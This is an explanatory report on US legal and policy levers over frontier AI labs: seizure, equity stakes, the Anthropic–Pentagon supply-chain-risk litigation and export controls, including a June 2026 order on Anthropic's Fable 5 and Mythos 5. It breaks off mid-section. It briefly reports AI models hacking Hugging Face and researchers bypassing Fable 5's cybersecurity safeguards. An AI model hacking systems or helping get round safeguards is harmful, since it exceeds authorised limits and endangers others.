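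Classification generally covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials cannot simply classify a private company's model. Nuclear weapons information is an exception, and can be secret even when private researchers produce it. But once a company does classified work, the government decides which employees may see the results. Some of a lab's engineers might then be unable to tell their colleagues how the government is using the model.

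None of these laws clearly lets an official switch off a dangerous American model that serves American customers. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

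### Seizure and the Constitution

The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would therefore need another source of authority.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman argued that the war effort needed steel and that the Constitution gave him the power to seize the mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three because no statute authorised the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the standard test of presidential power. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest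 when the president acts against Congress's will.

A presidential order to seize OpenAI's data centres without authorization from Congress would closely resemble Truman's order to seize the steel mills. The company could also point out that Congress once gave presidents a requisition power in the Defense Production Act and then let it lapse. The lapse doesn't prohibit seizures, but it would make it hard for the government to claim that Congress approved.

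A few narrower seizure laws are still in force. Under the Selective Service Act, for example, the president can take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote that law for factories and physical supplies, and a lab would surely argue that access to a model doesn't qualify. Congress could also pass a new law, perhaps quickly after a disaster, and *Youngstown* would then be much less of an obstacle.

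The government would still have to pay for a model it seized. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", normally market value, when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can extend to trade secrets, so model weights would probably qualify. The requirement makes seizure very expensive but not illegal. Payment may also come years later, after a long dispute over what the model was worth on the day the government took it.

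### Proposals for public ownership

In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic did not take part. By July the stake under discussion was 5%. Sam Altman had suggested that all the leading AI companies contribute the same share, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...* (Moon, 2026).

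A gift of shares avoids the problems of seizure because the company consents, but it would give the government very little control. OpenAI's foundation appoints all the company's directors, so a 5% shareholder could not replace any of them. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises a conflict of interest. A government that profits from a company's growth has a reason to regulate it lightly, and perhaps to treat rivals that gave no shares less favorably. OpenAI's talks with the government do not appear to have produced a deal.

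The chipmaker Intel is a recent precedent. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% without a board seat, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. Officials could bargain because Intel was waiting for the money.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go beyond donated shares and require AI companies to transfer equity to the government, a plan that a former White House AI czar called a "stupidity tax". A compulsory transfer would need an act of Congress and would invite a lawsuit over compensation. Congress has not enacted the plan.

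The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before they deploy advanced models. The department would also have to give Congress options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The bill mentions "potential nationalization" as one option, but it would not itself nationalize any company. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and it will lapse with this Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

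### Soft nationalization

The government can gain much of the same control gradually, without buying or seizing anything. It might start by requiring companies to report what they are building. Officials who know that a dangerous model is coming will want a say in its release, so reporting can lead to a system that permits release only under certain conditions. Once the armed forces or intelligence agencies depend on the model for their daily work, they have a reason to control updates, staff clearances and shutdowns.

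All of these steps have happened in some form, but not in order. The 2023 reporting duty had ended before the June 2026 order invited developers to offer the government early access to their models. The order gives the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA important roles in the early-access framework, so defence and intelligence officials are involved in civilian releases from the start. The Pentagon was already using Claude by then. The memorandum NSPM-11 later covered the last step, control over updates and shutdowns.

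The US government's influence over AI companies rests mostly on their consent. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Cooperation is quicker than litigation, and a company can in principle withdraw. But if a company agrees to a request because it fears losing contracts, there may be no formal order for a court to review, and the public may never learn what the government asked for.

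### What a seizure could lose

A government that took over a lab would get its computers and current models, but it might not keep the people who know how to build the next one. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier lab, describes this through a fictional conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in which the government demands access, then changes to the model, and finally control.

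The Pentagon wins access to an existing model, which falls behind its rivals within months. The Pentagon then demands a newer model, which refuses some military tasks. After a legal fight, Anthropic retrains it, but the work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four senior researchers leave within about a month. Investors start to worry about political risk, and Anthropic struggles to raise money for its computing contracts. The government rescues the company in return for board seats and more classified work, which slows research further. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

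In this thought experiment, every step goes badly for the government, but some of its premises are realistic. Much of what a lab's researchers know is not written down, such as which experiments failed, which odd results matter and who can fix a broken training run. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so these researchers can move to a rival, and many are rich enough to stop working. Meta spent heavily to hire top researchers from other labs and, by jhallard's account in early 2026, still had not caught up. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI showed how quickly staff can turn against the people formally in charge.

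The argument is weaker if the government only wants to use a model it already has or stop anyone else from using it. A seized model could still be useful for months, and switching one off takes few researchers. The staff may also matter less if AI takes over more of the research, as Anthropic plans. Whoever held the latest weights and enough compute could then keep improving the model with a much smaller team.

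## Who decides how armed forces may use a model?

In the United States, the Pentagon decides how its forces use a model, within the law and any limits it accepted when it bought the model. Anthropic's terms contained two such limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove them. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a procurement finding that a supplier threatens government systems. A federal court in California struck down one version of that designation in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld another in September, and Anthropic was still contesting it in November.

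### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a history, most of which neither side disputed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

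Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means letting Claude kill without a human making the decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these written limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, block a forbidden use, or switch off a model it had delivered. If an officer had used Claude to sift through millions of Americans' phone records, Anthropic would have learned about it from a leak, if at all.

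The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. While they were in place, it cleared Anthropic to work on Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

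Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

A military operation worsened the dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding,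 and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and delivered his ultimatum, including the threat to use the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, a day before the deadline.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban covered even work unrelated to military contracts, such as an army boot supplier using Claude to write its advertisements.

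The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Why the case ran in two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. They have similar purposes but different definitions, and Congress sent challenges under them to different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
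|---|---|---|
| Year of enactment | 2011 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also covers "manipulating" a product |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
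| Outcome for Anthropic | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also heard its challenge to the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction that suspended those orders and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to another supplier.

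On 8 April, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them for later. The judges weighed only the harm on each side, and thought a limited financial loss to one company mattered less than having courts manage how the military gets its AI during a war.

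The two early rulings did not contradict each other, because they concerned different designations and the second did not address whether the designation was lawful. By then the ban was also much narrower than Hegseth's post had described. Contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they could use it in work for other customers.

### Judge Lin's judgment

Judge Lin's final judgment, on 27 August, went heavily against the government. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She reasoned that the word "adversary" and the verbs around it describe covert sabotage, while Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term.

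The government's evidence was thin. Its entire rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Under the Pentagon's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it himself while negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

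The government's explanation also changed. In mid-March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach models on the Pentagon's systems, the government argued that the company might poison a future version. Yet in April officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it.

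The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all business with Anthropic. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quotes an industry group that welcomed the judgment because it removed uncertainty for companies that wanted to work with the government.

But Lin's judgment did not give suppliers a right to set terms for the military. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor, and federal agencies could still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic. She did not rule on whether the two limits were wise, and the 2018 law was outside her jurisdiction. She also rejected a claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

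On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) contrasted his statement with Lin's ruling. Michael was right about the designation under the 2018 law, which was still in force.

### The D.C. Circuit's final ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation 2–1. The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

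Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. The 2018 law covers the danger that any person might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Anthropic has no remote switch for Claude, but it trains every new version and so shapes what Claude will do. The Pentagon could avoid that influence only by keeping an old version, and the court said the Pentagon could not use AI "trapped in amber".

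Anthropic's other arguments also failed, according to Bot Mutiny. The Pentagon had skipped the advance notice that the law normally requires, but the court called any error harmless because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth, who rejected it. On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

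That finding is hard to reconcile with Lin's. She concluded that the contract dispute alone would not have led to the punishment, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under section 3252. That addresses the difference between the two definitions, but the courts still disagree about why the same officials acted as they did in the same week.

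Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", which appears in a list with "sabotage", should likewise mean something deceptive, so honestly enforcing a contract would not count. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

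Henderson's worry seems justified. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On the majority's reading, the law could therefore cover almost any AI supplier, and the secretary would decide which to exclude.

The ruling did not decide whether the government could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, and it did not revive the ban on all business with the company.

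On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

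### Should a supplier have a say?

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop paying for a war, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. The only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. case, summarised in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to fight. It adds that a vendor that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it never intends sabotage.

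A ban on "mass surveillance" is also hard to apply in practice, because the term has no sharp boundary. Suppose an analyst wants Claude to search the messages of a foreign spy network, and thousands of them turn out to come from Americans. Somebody has to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether that counts as mass surveillance. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception, which would be a bad way to run a war. The Pentagon's argument also holds for limits that Anthropic's supporters would dislike, such as a supplier's refusal to help defend an ally.

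Anthropic replies that it never claimed authority over the armed forces. It sells a product and knows how that product fails. If it believes that Claude will sometimes pick the wrong target, it can decline to sell Claude for choosing targets, as an aircraft maker refuses to certify a plane for loads it cannot carry. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic also argues that "lawful" is too weak a standard for surveillance. American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. No team of analysts could read all of it, but a model could combine it with other records to build a profile of nearly every adult in the country. Each step might be legal, because Congress wrote the relevant laws before such profiling was practical.

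The two limits need different defences. The argument about reliability will get weaker as models improve, and testing could eventually settle it. The surveillance limit is mainly a political judgement about what a government should be able to do, though Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more than its users intended. The Pentagon is right that this judgement normally belongs to elected officials. But a company can decline to take part without usurping their role, as long as they can use another supplier.

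The two positions are therefore more compatible than the rhetoric suggests. The Pentagon can refuse to buy a restricted product and Anthropic can refuse to sell an unrestricted one, and neither court denied either point. The courts disagreed about how far the Pentagon could go after the deal failed.

The best argument for going beyond a simple refusal to buy Claude is that a defence subcontractor could build it into a command system without the Pentagon choosing it, and Anthropic's limits would then apply to that system. The government made this argument to Lin, who noted that Michael had not mentioned it in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules appear to cover risky subcontractors.

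Refusal can be expensive. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the measures took effect. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that the publicity may also have won it customers. Anthropic survived, but Lin's injunction had blocked the widest measures since March. A small company that depended on defence contracts would probably have signed.

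The Pentagon was vulnerable too, because it relied on one company. Michael said in May that it had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor for classified systems and would never be so again. With several suppliers, the Pentagon loses less when one refuses, but each supplier has less power to insist on limits.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, the contract allows use for all lawful purposes but refers to specific laws and policies. The Pentagon may not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

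Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons applied regardless of what the law or Pentagon policy required. OpenAI's limit depends on that policy, so it could weaken if the Pentagon rewrote its rules. OpenAI said its contract guards against this by referring to the rules as they stood at signing, but outsiders cannot fully check this without seeing the whole contract.

However, OpenAI may have kept more practical control than Anthropic did. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and cleared staff involved, so it might be able to block a forbidden request. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that Lin's order quotes. But if the filters work, they give OpenAI the kind of influence that worried the D.C. Circuit. They could also conflict with NSPM-11, the June memorandum against letting vendors disable military AI.

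Other suppliers appear to have asked for less. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses on classified systems in February. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April. The agreement states that Google's models are not intended for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. This wording is much weaker than a ban, and the agreement gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

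Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of the uses Anthropic objected to, but did not keep other AI out of them. It may also have helped OpenAI get some limits in writing, since the Pentagon badly needed a replacement that week.

### The rules that remain

Under an "any lawful use" contract, the remaining limits come from the Constitution and statutes, the international law of war, and the Pentagon's own policies. Those policies contain the most specific rules on autonomous weapons, but they are also the easiest for officials to change.

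The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which depend on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

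Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use in the field. They check, among other things, that the weapon works in realistic conditions and that its operators can understand and stop it. Some types are exempt from this review, including systems that defend a manned ship or base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. When military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

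The directive also covers weapons much better than it covers advice. Suppose a language model ranks 200 possible targets overnight and an officer spends ten seconds approving each one. A human has selected every target, so the system may not count as an autonomous weapon, even though the officer is mostly trusting the model. Anthropic's limit might not have covered this case either.

Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the definitions need an update. This disagreement matters more now that contracts refer to Pentagon policy, because changing one definition could alter what several suppliers have agreed to.

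The secretary of defense can rewrite or cancel the directive without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change, but they cannot veto it. The president can also order a rewrite. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 ordered a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's guardrails on military AI.

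The executive branch can't change some surveillance rules on its own. Courts enforce the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and only Congress can change the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But many of the detailed rules on handling Americans' data come from an executive order and procedures that the attorney general approves, so the executive branch can revise those itself.

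The Pentagon is preparing to use far more autonomous systems and is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. It aims for the command to start work by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November that DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command would not itself change Directive 3000.09, but it would be a large organisation with a strong interest in quick approvals. Governments at the UN have only just agreed to start drafting international rules.

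### What Congress has done

Congress could settle much of this by prohibiting specific uses of AI. A prohibited use would no longer be lawful, so every "any lawful use" contract would exclude it. No company would have to negotiate the limit, and the secretary could not waive it unless the law allowed it. This would also meet the Pentagon's main objection, because elected representatives would have set the rule.

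A Senate committee took some steps in this direction in 2026 when it approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that one of them, which Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill, is meant to keep humans in authority over the use of lethal force. A commander can be responsible for an attack without choosing each target, so the amendment's effect would depend on what the commander had to know and approve.

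Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the Senate's efforts in July but argued that important gaps remained in civilian protection. In October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong guardrails in the final bill.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December, as Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The parts on procurement and research include several sections on autonomy and AI. One sets standards for networked autonomous systems that shoot down small drones, another sets autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, and a third creates a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. No section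 heading in those two parts refers to human control over lethal force or to surveillance. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it, before it became law.

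## How do export controls decide who may use powerful AI?

Export controls let the Commerce Department stop a company from supplying foreigners anywhere, including those living in the United States. They reach further than procurement rules, which affect what the government and its contractors may buy. The department has mostly used export controls to keep advanced chips out of China. In June 2026 it used them on two of Anthropic's models, and every customer, including Americans, lost access that evening.

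### How a licence requirement works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch power over "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls, sets the details in the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter has to answer roughly four questions:

1. Do the regulations cover the item? They cover nearly everything that comes from the United States, and some foreign products made with American technology. They leave out information that is already public, such as a scientific paper.
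2. Is the item on the Commerce Control List? Each entry has a code. Advanced AI chips, for example, fall under 3A090.
3. Where is it going? BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and D:4 includes the Gulf states. The same chip can need a licence for Riyadh but not for Berlin.
4. Who will use it, and for what? Even an unlisted item can need a licence if the exporter knows that, say, a Russian military intelligence agency will use it.

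A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, which consults other departments before it approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions.

Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. If a chip designer in California shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose, so the engineer could see the blueprints after getting a green card.

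BIS can also write privately to a company to say it now needs a licence for something the published rules allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, often ahead of a public rule. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, received one in August 2022. Wilfully violating the 2018 Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so companies have much more to fear from defying such a letter than from defying an order under the Defense Production Act.

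### Chip rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100, to keep them from Chinese military and surveillance agencies, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The rule depended on a measure of speed that the regulations now call total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits.

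The A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. But the rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia sold China the A800, which computed just as fast but had a slower connection. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which ended sales of the A800. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including the Gulf states, partly because chips could reach China through them. Because the limits were numerical, Nvidia could again design a chip to fit them, the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,400 but fast memory that made it good at running finished models.

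In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close partners could have bought the chips with few limits, while most other countries, including the Gulf states, would have had national quotas. China could not have bought them at all. The rule also created entry 4E091, the first control on model weights, which covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not cover published weights.

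The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from allies that disliked their quotas. It formally removed most of the rule eighteen months later. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The administration made individual deals instead. It halted H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue. The legal basis for taking a share was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids charging for a licence application. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to each of two companies, one in the United Arab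 Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, in return for a 25% share.

Few H200s reached China at first. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Yet on 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's government was also deciding which companies could import the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August. The American licences reportedly allow each firm up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay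 outside mainland China. By August, Chinese chips had already taken much of the market.

### The terms now in force

BIS issued its current rules on 19 November 2026. Buyers in China and the Gulf need a licence for advanced chips. So do buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS added because it feared that chips there would end up serving China. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment.

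The largest change concerns rented computing. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that work as a single network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

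The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule and directed its release, according to a press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as evidence that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The law gives the Commerce Department authority over export controls, but the White House can evidently overrule the department.

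Congress may soon limit the president's ability to make deals. The defence bill released on 8 December reportedly includes three bills on chip exports: the AI OVERWATCH Act on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, the Chip Security Act on smuggling and the MATCH Act on chip-making equipment. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) notes that none is law yet. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supports the three bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

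### Smuggling, renting and China's compute gap

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range mostly reflects how little outsiders can see, but individual cases confirm that the trade is large. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, has also said that some of the company's chips reached China despite the controls, according to Techkoll.

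Chinese firms could also get computing power without smuggling chips. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials feared some had bought Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. The officials issued new guidance to stop this. Other firms rented computing power from companies such as Megaspeed International, which used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. The chips stayed outside China, and the customers used them over the internet. The November rule is mainly a response to this rental business.

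Even so, China seems to have far less compute than the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Comparing two sites leaves out smuggled and rented chips, and China would probably have trailed in chip-making without any controls on chip sales. The gap still suggests the controls have made compute scarcer for Chinese developers. Scarcity limits how many customers a lab can serve and how many experiments it can run, but does not prevent it from training a capable model.

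### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity tasks, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Officials worried that hostile users could do the same and use the model for hacking.

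On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in San Francisco. Lutnick gave no reason but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Newstimes (2026).

Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice. An AI company usually knows which organisation holds an account, but not the citizenship of everyone who uses it. Many requests also come from software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that sales software or a coding tool might be sending work to the models on behalf of foreign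 staff who had never opened an Anthropic account.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company had seen the bypass used to find only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic thought no company could make a model impossible to bypass, so the order's standard would stop nearly every new release.

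Anthropic obviously had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government published no evidence against its account. The company had also contributed to the alarm by arguing that the first Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the government had simply taken Anthropic at its word. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that, before the letter was sent, officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and Amodei had resisted.

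### How the government lifted it

On 26 June, after daily talks, Lutnick wrote in a second letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. The partners were more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable 5 stayed under the full licence requirement.

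The rules on paper differed sharply from the access people actually had:

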